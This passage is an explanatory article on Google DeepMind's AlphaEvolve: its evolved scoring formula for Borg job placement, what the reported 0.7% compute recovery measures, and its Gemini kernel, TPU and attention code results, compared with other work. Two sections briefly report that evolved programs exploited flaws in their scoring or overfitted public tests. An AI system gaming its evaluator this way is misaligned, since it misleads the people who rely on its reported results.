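# AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres and the 0.7% of compute it recovered

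## How Google assigns jobs to machines and how AlphaEvolve searches for code

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves computer code. Language models generate changes to a program, an automatic test scores each changed version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. One of its first uses was on Borg, which assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines. Google now uses this formula across its whole fleet and says it recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources.

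The company announced this on 14 May 2025 in a blog post, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Novikov, Vũ and colleagues' *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a white paper dated two days later, gives the technical account and also reports a 1% cut in the training time of Gemini, Google's family of language models. The team posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in June 2025.

### Borg

Borg runs almost everything Google runs. *Yet More Google Compute Cluster Trace Data* (Wilkes, 2020) mentions both Google Docs and the company's cloud products. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest public description of the system. Borg manages machines in groups called cells, with a median size of about 10,000 machines. A user submits a job and states how many processor cores (CPU) and how much memory it needs, and sometimes how much disk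 space. A job consists of one or more tasks that run the same program, and Borg places these tasks on machines. Novikov and colleagues refer simply to jobs, since the distinction doesn't matter here.

Borg first looks for machines that could run the job. They must meet any conditions the user has set, such as a type of processor, and have enough of every resource. Resources held by a less important job count as available, since Borg can evict that job. Borg then scores each of these machines and picks the best. The score depends only partly on how well the job packs. Borg also favours machines that already hold a copy of the program's files, tries to evict as little as possible, and spreads tasks over separate power supplies so that one failure does not stop them all.

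Several cells received more than 10,000 tasks a minute, so a scoring rule that was slow to compute would be of little use. Verma and colleagues describe the shortcuts that let Borg keep up. It reuses old scores until something relevant changes, and it examines machines in random order, stopping once it has found enough feasible ones. Even an ideal scoring rule would therefore choose the best machine from a sample.

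### Stranded resources

Suppose machine A has 8 free cores and 16 GB of free memory, and machine B has 8 free cores and 48 GB. A job arrives that needs 2 cores and 16 GB. Putting it on A would strand A's other 6 free cores, meaning that no job could use them, because every job needs some memory and A would have none left. This would happen even though A looks like the natural choice, since the job fits its memory exactly and leaves the roomier machine alone.

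The next job needs 8 cores and 16 GB. It fits only on B, which then has 32 GB of memory and no cores free. A third job needs 6 cores and 32 GB. The two machines together have exactly that much free, but neither can run it. If the first job had gone to B, all three would have fitted with nothing left over.

But A would have been the right choice for the first job if the second had needed 8 cores and 48 GB, because only B, without the first job on it, would have had room.

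Capacity can also go to waste through fragmentation, where a machine has some of everything free but too little of it for any waiting job. Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes, in *Evaluating job packing in warehouse-scale computing*, give a rough idea of how much capacity the two problems waste together. They took a snapshot of a Google cluster from August 2013, kept only the high-priority jobs, and found that these held 68% of the CPU and 48% of the memory. They then filled the gaps with small identical units, each 5% of the size of a median machine, until no more would fit. By then, about 80% of the CPU and 62% of the memory was in use. The waste is probably lower in normal running, because the low-priority jobs they removed would usually occupy some of the gaps.

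How much capacity is stranded depends on which jobs are expected to arrive. Six free cores on a machine with 2 GB of free memory, for example, are wasted only if typical jobs need a lot of memory. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google measures stranding for virtual machines, the software-defined computers that cloud customers rent. A simulation starts from the current state of the physical machines and adds a representative mix of virtual machines until no more will fit. Whatever remains free counts as stranded.

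### Why the packing is hard

The underlying problem is called vector bin packing. *An Asymptotic Lower Bound for Online Vector Bin Packing* (Bansal and Cohen, 2020) defines each item *i* as a list of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, where *w*ᵢ(*j*) is the share of a machine's resource *j* that the item needs. If the resources are CPU and memory, *d* is 2. A set of items fits into one bin if, for every resource *j*, their *w*ᵢ(*j*) sum to at most 1, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. In the online version, the items arrive one at a time, and the packer must place each one "immediately and irrevocably".

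Packing in two dimensions is harder than in one, even when every item is known in advance. In one dimension, efficient methods can get as close to the optimum as desired on large inputs. *There is no APTAS for 2-dimensional vector bin packing* (2021) repaired a flawed older proof that no such family of methods exists in two dimensions, under the standard assumption that P and NP differ.

Packing is harder when future items are unknown. Online methods, which must work without that knowledge, are usually measured by their competitive ratio, which compares the number of bins a method uses in the worst case with the number needed with full foresight. Bansal and Cohen report that in one dimension the best known method achieves a ratio of about 1.58 on large inputs, and that no method can get below 1.54. *Online bin packing with cardinality constraints resolved* (2016) showed that in two dimensions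 every online method has a ratio above 2.

These proofs assume that an adversary picks the items, which Google's users are not. Borg's task also differs from the textbook one in that its machines come in many sizes, jobs release their space when they finish, and the goal is to fit more work into an existing fleet. Still, the proofs show that no scoring rule can do well on every possible stream of jobs. A good rule has to suit the jobs that actually arrive, so it makes sense to tune one against records of past workloads.

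Google's mix of jobs is hard to tune for. Verma and colleagues found few obvious correlations between the CPU and the memory that jobs request, so a machine's use of the two can easily become unbalanced. According to Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes, the scheduler typically does not know how long a job will last, and it may be minutes or months. Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) report in *Borg* that the top 1% of jobs consume over 99% of resources and that clusters vary a great deal, so a rule that works in one cluster might do badly in another.

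### How Borg scored machines before

Borg's first scoring method, a variant of an algorithm called E-PVM, combined all resources into a single score and chose the machine where adding the job raised that score least. In practice, this spread work across all the machines, which left headroom for sudden load but few machines with enough space for a large job. The opposite policy, best fit, fills machines as tightly as possible. This keeps some machines empty for large jobs but hurts users who underestimate what their jobs need.

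By 2015 Google had moved to a hybrid designed to reduce stranded resources. Verma and colleagues reported that it packed about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit on Google's workloads, but they did not publish the formula. Ling and colleagues later described scheduling for cloud virtual machines only, where a method called Waste Minimization had replaced best fit several years earlier. It is meant to leave free space in shapes that match the requests Google expects. Borg applies its criteria for these virtual machines in strict order, using each one only to break ties left by those before it, and packing comes near the end of the list.

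Sliwko (2025) notes in *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* that Kubernetes, a widely used open-source cluster manager, also has a routine that scores machines by the balance of their CPU and memory.

AlphaEvolve's search started from the scoring rule then in production. Novikov and colleagues do not print that rule, so outsiders cannot compare it with the new one. It was presumably already fairly good, since Google's engineers had worked on stranding for about a decade.

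### One turn of the AlphaEvolve loop

AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs, each stored with the scores it has earned. A single turn runs like this:

1. The system draws a parent program from the database, along with some other earlier attempts to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt for a language model. The prompt contains the parent's code, the earlier attempts with their scores, and instructions for proposing a change. Users can add background such as equations or research papers.
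3. The model replies with an edit: an exact passage to find in the parent, and new code to put in its place. If the program is very short, the model can write the whole thing out again.
4. The system applies the edit, which produces a child program. The evaluator, a piece of code that a person has written beforehand, runs the child and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.
5. The child goes into the database with its scores, and later turns can build on it.

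Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains a network to classify images. The parent program reaches 86.2% accuracy, and an earlier attempt reached 79.6%. The model writes in a comment that the network is too small, doubles its main building blocks from three to six, and replaces the routine that adjusts the network during training. The model may be wrong about all of this, but the evaluator trains the altered network and measures it, so a bad idea will show up in the score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens this process to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations and the evaluator testing their fitness. However, the evaluator will not catch a flaw that it does not measure.

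AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of good programs, because a search that always continued from the best one could easily get stuck on a mediocre idea. It does this partly by letting separate populations develop side by side. The system also runs many turns at once. In the May 2025 version, a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, generated most of the suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ones. Users can arrange the tests in stages of rising difficulty, so that poor candidates are rejected early. This leaves more computing time for testing the promising ones, and Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible.

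Decent evidence suggests that the evolutionary loop contributes something beyond the language models. On two mathematical problems, the team compared the full system with a version that gave the model the same starting program every time, and that version did clearly worse on both. The team did not repeat the comparison for scheduling, and an "early version" of AlphaEvolve found the Borg rule. That rule had been in production for more than a year by May 2025, and Google released Gemini 2.0 only in December 2024, so older models almost certainly wrote it.

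### What people supply

The white paper's overview diagram assigns the "What?" to a human and the "How?" to AlphaEvolve. The human provides a starting program, markers in the code, and the evaluator. The starting program has to be complete, though it can be crude. The markers are comments around the blocks AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and everything outside them stays fixed. AlphaEvolve supplies the prompts and edits, keeps the records, and chooses which programs to build on. Google has since turned the system into a commercial product, and customers provide much the same things. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, lists a baseline algorithm and a definition of how to score candidates among the things they must bring.

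Accounts differ on how much work it takes to set up AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments "in a matter of hours". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer the search towards valid solutions. Both can be true, because only some problems come with an obvious score.

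For scheduling, the evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres. Verma and colleagues described one such simulator, Fauxmaster, in 2015. It contains a complete copy of Borg's central production code and can load saved states of real cells. Novikov and colleagues do not name the simulator they used, but Google clearly had a way to test scheduling rules before AlphaEvolve.

### FunSearch

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). FunSearch ran the same kind of loop on a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, judged it by one score, and needed millions of samples from a fairly small model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of hundreds of lines in any programming language and optimize several scores at once, and it needs only thousands of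 samples from stronger models. Its tests can also run for hours, while FunSearch's had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor.

The Borg rule is a single function, short enough for FunSearch to have handled. FunSearch had already tackled a simpler, related problem when Romera-Paredes and colleagues used it to evolve a rule for online bin packing with one resource. Like the Borg rule, this rule scores every bin, and the item goes to the bin with the highest score. Starting from best fit, FunSearch arrived at rules that put an item into a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin with more room. This avoids leaving small gaps that never get filled. On simulated streams of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the evolved rule exceeded that minimum by 0.03%. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggested job scheduling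 as an application. Borg's version of the problem adds a second resource, which makes stranding possible.

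## The evolved scoring rule and what the 0.7% measures

The rule uses four numbers: the CPU and memory that a job needs, and the CPU and memory that a machine has free. Novikov and colleagues print it as a seven-line function. If *c* is the CPU required divided by the CPU free, and *m* is the memory required divided by the memory free, then

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Every score is negative, and the machine whose score is closest to zero ranks first. *c* and *m* are the shares of the free CPU and memory that the job would take up, though the printed code misleadingly calls them "residuals".

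### How the formula ranks machines

The last two terms measure the balance between CPU and memory. If *x* is *m*/*c*, they add up to *x* + 1/*x*, or 2 + (*x* − 1)²/*x*, which has its minimum of 2 when *c* and *m* are equal. The job then takes the same share of the machine's free CPU as of its free memory, because the machine's free resources are in the same proportion as the job's requirements. The resources left over are also in that proportion, so the job does not use up one and strand the other.

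The first two terms, *c* + *m*, are smaller on machines with more free capacity, so they favour those machines. The table ranks five machines for a job that needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB.

| Free before | *c* | *m* | *c* + *m* | *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 CPUs, 80 GB | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.50 | −2.80 | 36 CPUs, 64 GB |
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −3.00 | 4 CPUs, 16 GB |
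| 5 CPUs, 20 GB | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.00 | −3.60 | 1 CPU, 4 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −4.00 | nothing |
| 16 CPUs, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 3.51 | −4.56 | 12 CPUs, 4 GB |

The machine with 16 CPUs and 20 GB comes last because the job would leave it with 12 CPUs and only 4 GB, and few jobs could use those CPUs. The top machine is somewhat unbalanced but ranks first because it has so much room. Room can offset only a limited imbalance, because *c* + *m* is at most 2 on any machine that can hold the job. Once one share is about 3.7 times the other, a perfectly balanced machine that can hold the job always scores higher, however little room it has.

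In the fourth row, the job would fill the machine exactly, yet three other machines rank above it. Best fit and the bin-packing rules that FunSearch evolved would both choose that machine first. On its own, the new formula therefore tends to spread work out, which has the same drawback for large jobs as Borg's first scoring method. Borg's other criteria may offset this, but Google has not explained how they interact.

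In the three-job example from the previous section, the formula gives the first job a score of −5.5 on machine A and about −2.67 on machine B. The job goes to B, and all three jobs fit. The formula uses no information about later jobs, so if the second job had needed 8 cores and 48 GB, the first would still have gone to B, which would have been the wrong machine.

Balancing CPU against memory is a familiar idea that Kubernetes also uses. In *Learning Virtual Machine Scheduling in Cloud Computing through Language Agents* (2025), a language model also wrote placement rules that combine balance with tightness of fit. AlphaEvolve added a particular way of trading balance against spare capacity that suited Google's workloads.

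### Zero requests and unsuitable machines

The printed formula divides by zero if a job needs no CPU or no memory. Google's production code presumably checks for exact zeros or never passes such a job to the formula. Very small requests are not a problem. As the CPU request shrinks, *m*/*c* dominates the other terms and every score becomes hugely negative, but the order of the machines still makes sense, and the job goes to the machine with the least free CPU per gigabyte of free memory.

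The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. Novikov and colleagues therefore call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction".

Nor does the formula decide alone, since Borg weighs its score "among other objectives".

### From the simulator to the fleet

During the search, Google's simulator scored each candidate rule on historical snapshots of workloads and capacity from across the fleet. The team then tested the winning rule on recent workload and capacity data that the search had not used. It beat the rule in production, and Google rolled it out to the entire fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout "confirmed the simulator results" and showed that the rule recovered 0.7% of compute on average.

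This is good evidence by the standards of the field. Testing on unseen data guards against a rule that only fits quirks of the old snapshots, and measuring on real machines guards against flaws in the simulator. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) surveys systems in which language models design policies for scheduling, serving and placing AI workloads. Most of the evidence it covers comes from simulation, and AlphaEvolve is the only one with a reported production deployment. The survey also warns that evolved policies can overfit the evaluator, and that programs in several studies exploited flaws in the scoring.

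The main weakness is that every step took place inside Google. Google did not publish the gain the simulator predicted, so "confirmed" could mean a close match or only a gain in the same direction.

The team preferred the rule to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which choices give good results. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, but they give no figures for the comparison. The practical advantages are easy to believe, because if Borg puts a job on an unexpected machine, an engineer can work out the formula's scores for that machine and the alternatives by hand.

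According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule was in use by mid-May 2024, so the 0.7% comes from work by an early version of AlphaEvolve that used models older than Gemini 2.0.

### What the 0.7% means

The 0.7% is a share of the whole fleet's compute. In a fleet of a million equal machines, the new rule would recover about 7,000 machines' worth of capacity that the old rule would have stranded. The word "continuously" in Google's statements means that the gain lasts, not that it grows by 0.7% a year. After two years, the extra capacity would still be about 7,000 machines' worth, unless the fleet had grown or its workloads had changed.

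The 0.7% is a share of the whole fleet's compute, so the share of stranded capacity that the rule recovered would be larger. For example, if 7% of the fleet had been stranded before, the rule would have recovered a tenth of the stranded capacity. Google has not published the real starting level. Jobs can use the recovered capacity, but how much extra work gets done depends on whether jobs are waiting for it.

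Google has left several other things undisclosed:

- How it combines CPU and memory into one number. A rule that recovered 1% of the CPU and 0.4% of the memory would score 0.7% on a simple average, but a different figure if Google weighted the two by cost.
- How much the gain varies. The average could be over clusters, over time or both, and some clusters may have done worse under the new rule.
- How it made the measurement. A comparison of the fleet before and after the rollout would pick up other changes made at the same time. Running both rules side by side in similar clusters would avoid this. Google may also have relied partly on simulation, since Ling and colleagues describe it measuring stranding for virtual machines that way.
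- Whether AI chips count. The formula looks only at CPU and memory. Machines that hold TPUs have both, but Google does not say whether the TPUs themselves are part of the total.

The wording leaves these points unclear. The white paper refers to "fleet-wide compute resources" and the announcement to "worldwide" ones, while a Google Cloud page about the technology gives the same 0.7% for "global compute resources".

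### What outsiders can test

Anyone can run the formula on public data. *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (2026) compares placement methods on records of virtual machines from Microsoft Azure and Huawei Cloud, and Google has released traces from Borg itself. Nobody appears to have published a test of the formula on any of these datasets.

Such a trial could show whether the formula beats best fit on other workloads, but it could not confirm the 0.7%, because outsiders lack the old rule, Google's simulator and the rest of Borg's scoring code. A poor result would also be weak evidence against Google's figure, since Novikov and colleagues describe the formula as "tailored to Google's workloads and capacity".

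Rules tailored to one workload often do worse on others. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, used a similar search to write rules for what a full cache should discard. They evolved eight rules, each on a single record of past requests. Every rule matched or beat all 14 established methods on its own record. Depending on the rule, it beat all 14 on 14% to 64% of the other records in the same collection. Google's rule could likewise become less effective if the mix of jobs in its data centres changes over time.

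The closest public test of evolved packing rules is by Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*. They had a language model write rules for placing virtual machines on as few physical machines as possible, within CPU and memory limits, and tested them on Azure data. The rules evolved with their best method needed 8.5% fewer machines on average than tight packing, a version of best fit. This is far more than 0.7%, but Google's baseline was a production rule that its engineers had already designed to reduce stranding. The 8.5% is also a reduction in the machines needed for a given load, whereas the 0.7% is capacity recovered in an existing fleet.

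Karimi and colleagues mainly studied how a good average can hide poor results in some cases. Most searches of this kind, including AlphaEvolve, select rules by average performance. On a different task, choosing which requests to admit to a batch on AI chips, rules selected this way raised the value of the admitted requests by about 30% on average, but did worse than first come, first served on 7.5% of the request streams. When the researchers instead selected rules by their worst 5% of results relative to that baseline, the average gain fell to 12.3%, and the rules did worse than the baseline on fewer than 0.01% of streams. On a synthetic version of online packing with two resources, evolved rules improved the average, but none of five runs produced a rule that the researchers could certify as better in the worst cases. These results make the missing information about variation across Google's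 clusters more important.

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied OpenEvolve, an open-source program based on AlphaEvolve's main ideas, to 11 problems in computer systems. One was how to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible. Cloud companies sell spare machines, called spot instances, for 60% to 90% less than the normal price, but can take them back at any time, and each switch between machines takes time. Once a job falls behind schedule, the best published policy takes any spot instance it can get, even one that will probably disappear soon. The evolved policy tracks how stable recent instances have been and waits for a better one if there is still time.

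In simulation, this raised savings by 7% on average over the published policy, and by up to 16.7% on a single record. The search took five hours and cost less than $20. It used 30% of the records for feedback. The final results cover the full set, apparently including that 30%, so the test was less strict than Google's.

Cheng and colleagues also tried a harder version in which jobs can move between regions. In the detailed results, the cost is 26% lower than with a baseline that the team adapted because no published policy existed. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives the improvement as 48%. The 26% figure is safer to cite because it also appears in the abstract and the results table.

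### What the evolutionary search contributes

A high score does not show that a search has found a new idea. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only the numerical constants, using a standard optimization method with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the adjusted program matched or beat the best one from the full run. Much of the improvement late in a run can therefore come from simple tuning. On programming contests, two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that higher scores on the public tests did not carry over to hidden ones.

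All four terms in the Borg formula have the same weight, so it has no constants to tune and its advantage must come from its form. But Google's old rule may well have had constants, and the company does not say whether adjusting them would have recovered some of the same capacity. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.7% required a new formula.

People can sometimes write a better rule once they understand why an evolved one works. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) re-examined the rules that FunSearch evolved for packing with one resource. One rule has 11 conditions, several of which have no effect in practice. Bins in that test hold 150 units and items measure 20 to 100. The rule treats a fit as tight if it would leave at most 7 units free, and otherwise looks for a bin that would have more than 21 left.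 It improved on best fit by about 2% with 500 items, but did worse with fewer than 90. A second rule was so opaque that working out what it did took several rounds of experiments.

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers that performed better and worked on a wider range of problems. The Borg formula is much easier to analyse than the rules they studied, so Google's claim of interpretability is well supported. The formula's simplicity also suggests that an engineer could have found it, though Google's engineers had not in about a decade of working on the problem.

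### Lifetime-aware scheduling

Google has also improved Borg's packing by other means. The evolved formula ignores how long jobs will run, but Google's researchers designed scheduling methods for cloud virtual machines that use this information. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) describes the results of this project, the LAVA work mentioned earlier.

Most of the virtual machines that Google schedules (88%) last less than an hour, but these use only 2% of the resources. A few long-lived ones therefore matter most, and a single one can keep a whole physical machine occupied. The researchers trained a model that predicts a range of possible lifetimes for a virtual machine and updates the prediction as it runs. In one example, the expected lifetime at the start is 0.2 days. If the virtual machine is still running after a day, the expected remaining lifetime is 4 days, and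 after a week it is 10 days.

The method Google has deployed adds these predictions to Borg's existing scores. It favours physical machines whose virtual machines should all finish at about the same time, so that more machines become completely empty. Empty machines are useful for maintenance and for very large virtual machines. A second method, tested only in simulation, fills gaps beside long-lived virtual machines with ones that should finish much sooner. It raised the share of empty machines by another 0.4 percentage points.

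Worah and Maas report that the deployed method raised the share of empty machines by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points in pilots and fleet-wide rollouts. They estimate that one point is typically worth 1% of a cluster's capacity. In some pilots the method also reduced CPU stranding by about 3% and memory stranding by 2%, though they do not say whether these are percentage points or shares of the stranded amount.

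This method seems to have saved more where it applies than the evolved formula did on average. But it covers only virtual machines, and Google does not publish what share of its fleet they occupy, so the total savings cannot be compared. The project also shows that Borg can use a learned model, which the team built directly into the scheduler. A typical prediction takes 9 microseconds. Speed alone need not have ruled out a neural network, although deep reinforcement learning would have posed different problems.

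The lifetime method has been in production since early 2024, and the evolved formula was live by mid-May of that year. If the two rollouts overlapped, a simple before-and-after comparison for the formula could have included some of the lifetime method's gains.

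## The gains in Gemini training, chip design and attention code

Novikov and colleagues report three engineering results besides the scheduling rule. Google deployed a faster way to run a matrix multiplication in Gemini's training. It also accepted a small circuit change for a future version of its AI chip, the TPU. The team demonstrated faster code for running a large model on graphics chips (GPUs) but reports no deployment of it.

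### Tiling a matrix multiplication

Training a model like Gemini consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A TPU does the arithmetic quickly, but most of these matrices don't fit in its fast on-chip memory. The program that multiplies them, called a kernel, therefore splits them into tiles and works on a few at a time.

Tile size matters because it determines how often the chip rereads the same data. If both matrices are 4,096 by 4,096 and the kernel computes the result in tiles of 128 by 128, it reads each input matrix from the slower memory 32 times. With tiles of 512 by 512 it reads each one only 8 times, but every tile of the result takes up 16 times as much fast memory. The kernel also wastes work when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into tiles. A matrix with 4,100 rows, for example, needs a ninth row of 512-row tiles for its last four rows.

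The best tile size also depends on the chip's multiplication unit, the operations before and after the multiplication, and compiler details. Engineers can test many tile sizes for each matrix shape, but they have to repeat the tests whenever a shape changes, which interrupts research. They can instead write a heuristic that picks a size for any shape, but this is slow and difficult. Google's experts had already designed such a heuristic, and AlphaEvolve's task was to find a better one.

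The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs rather than in a simulator. The team automatically collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, then used half of them to guide the search and the other half to test whether the heuristic worked more generally. This is a reasonable test, but it gives weaker evidence about future models, whose shapes may differ from those in either half.

AlphaEvolve could change only how the kernel divided up the multiplication, so a bad heuristic could slow the kernel but not change its result, apart from tiny rounding differences if the numbers were added in a different order.

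The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' version, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%. Novikov and colleagues do not report how much the gain varied between shapes, or whether the 23% comes only from the shapes kept for testing.

They also report that the work took days of automated experiments rather than "several months of dedicated engineering effort". In the announcement, Novikov and colleagues had written "weeks" instead of months. The saving is large either way, but Google does not say whether the days include setting up the evaluator.

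### How 23% becomes 1%

A faster kernel shortens only the part of training in which it runs. If the kernel takes up a share *f* of training time, and its runtime falls by a share *r*, total training time falls by *f* × *r*. Here that product is 1%. The value of *f* depends on what "23% speedup" means:

- If the kernel's runtime fell by 23%, *r* is 0.23 and *f* is 0.01 / 0.23, or about 4.3%.
- If the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, *r* is 1 − 1/1.23, or about 0.187, and *f* is about 5.3%.

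The kernel therefore took roughly 4 to 5% of training time before the change. The estimate is rough because the 1% is rounded. If the true reduction was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share could have been between about 2% and 8%. The estimate also assumes that the whole saving shortened training. If the chips were exchanging data while the kernel ran, some of the time saved may have been lost waiting for that data, and the kernel's share would have to be larger.

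Even if this kernel took no time at all, training time would fall by only 4 to 5%. Matrix multiplication as a whole almost certainly takes up a much larger share of training time, so this kernel must handle only part of it. Larger savings would require improving other kernels too.

A 1% reduction would still shorten a 100-day training run by a day. Novikov and colleagues call the reduction "corresponding", which doesn't make clear whether they timed whole training runs or calculated the figure from the kernel's share of training time.

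### The TPU circuit

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a language such as Verilog, and software called a synthesis tool turns the description into logic gates. Google gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Engineers had already heavily optimized this code. Google wanted to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it computes.

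AlphaEvolve found a simple circuit rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. Novikov and colleagues do not show the circuit, but a made-up example shows how bits can be unnecessary. The sum of two 8-bit numbers never needs more than 9 bits, so if a design sets aside 12 bits for it, three of them are always zero and can be removed. TPU designers checked that the rewritten circuit was correct, and Google integrated the change into an upcoming TPU.

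However, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis tools independently found the same improvement later in the design process, so the finished chip would probably have been just as small and efficient without AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's advantage was finding the change earlier, in code that engineers read. The team gives no figures for area or power.

Google's later descriptions leave this out. In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) told prospective customers that AlphaEvolve had "accelerated the design of our next-generation TPUs".

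In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for designing TPUs. They quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into next-generation TPU silicon. This could be a different circuit from the earlier rewrite, since the white paper called that one simple. Google hasn't published the design or what it saves, so the claim is hard to assess.

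### Attention code

Attention, the core operation of transformers, combines information from different parts of the input. Transformers are the type of network behind Gemini and most other language models. Google runs a fast version of attention called FlashAttention. A compiler called XLA translates the FlashAttention kernel and the code around it into instructions for a particular chip. AlphaEvolve edited an intermediate form of this code, which the compiler produces for debugging and engineers do not normally edit.

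The team tried this on one configuration of a transformer that runs on GPUs at large scale. AlphaEvolve made the attention kernel 32% faster than the compiler's already optimized output, and made the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster. The gain for the two parts together must lie between these figures. Novikov and colleagues do not report the gain for the whole model, which would be smaller because a transformer also does other work.

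Correctness was harder to guarantee than it was for tiling, because these edits could change what the code computes. The evaluator compared every candidate with the original on random inputs. Such tests can miss rare cases, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

### Databases and compilers

The May 2026 update includes two newer results from Google's software. One concerns Spanner, Google's distributed database, which regularly reorganizes its stored data and so writes more to storage than users save. AlphaEvolve improved the rules for this reorganization and reduced the amount written for each byte saved by 20%, for example from 10 bytes to 8. Novikov and colleagues do not describe the old rules or how they measured the change.

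The other result is a reduction of "nearly 9%" in the storage that software takes up, from new compiler strategies that drew on AlphaEvolve's work. The figure probably comes from a project that *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The project used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the part of LLVM, a widely used compiler, that decides when to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code. Copying usually makes a program larger, but if only one place calls the function, the compiler can delete the original and the program shrinks.

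Across more than ten of Google's production programs, the evolved rule made the files 8.79% smaller on average than LLVM's standard heuristic did. The neural network Google was already using for this decision made them 8.52% smaller, so the evolved rule's files were only about 0.3% smaller than the network's. The rule's main advantage is that it is 143 lines of ordinary code, which engineers can read and maintain, and the compiler doesn't have to run a neural network.

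Making programs faster proved harder. A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting from a rule that never copied any function, stalled while its programs were still 2.4% slower than those built with LLVM's heuristic. A search with the newer Gemini 3 Pro from the same starting point had not beaten the heuristic after about a week. Gemini 3 Pro beat it, by 0.61%, only when Chen and colleagues gave it the older model's best rule to build on. That gain is small, but LLVM's engineers have worked on this heuristic for decades, and the test used a large real program.

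### Kernels at other organizations

Meta has deployed its own system. *KernelEvolve* (2025, revised July 2026) describes how language models write and improve kernels for the models that rank advertisements and other content. These kernels run on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on MTIA, Meta's own chip. Because public training data contains little about MTIA, the system looks up the chip's details in a knowledge base while it works.

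Meta reports that its system produces kernels that run up to 17 times as fast as the versions in PyTorch, a standard AI software library, and cuts development time from weeks to hours. The system also produced correct kernels for all 160 standard operations the team tried on each of three types of chip.

Meta's factor of 17 is a best case against general-purpose code, while Google's 23% is an average against a heuristic that experts had designed for the same kernel, so the two figures are not directly comparable. For Meta, having a working kernel can matter more than its speed. Its advertising models use over 200 operations to prepare data. If one of these has no kernel for a new chip, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate machines, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to requests that must finish in under 100 milliseconds.

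Research outside Google shows how much TPU speedups depend on the baseline. *We pointed our automatic agent builder at TPU docs* (Hong, 2026) describes Autocomp, a UC Berkeley system that also uses language models to optimize code. Autocomp made production TPU kernels, including FlashAttention, up to 1.41 times as fast, and programs without specially written kernels up to 4.37 times as fast. The 1.41 figure makes Google's 23% more believable, since it suggests that even production TPU kernels can have considerable room for improvement.

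Two new benchmarks are meant to make such comparisons fairer. *JAXBench* (Reddi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 TPU tasks, eight of which come with hand-optimized kernels to beat. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) scores GPU kernels by how close they come to the hardware's limits, so a slow baseline cannot inflate the result.

Any Google Cloud customer has also been able to buy AlphaEvolve since July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, quote the payments company Klarna, which says it doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs. Klarna measured this against its existing pipeline but does not say how well optimized that was. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to write GPU kernels for its Frontier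 supercomputer. It called the work "an encouraging first step" but did not report a speedup figure.

### Processor design in simulation

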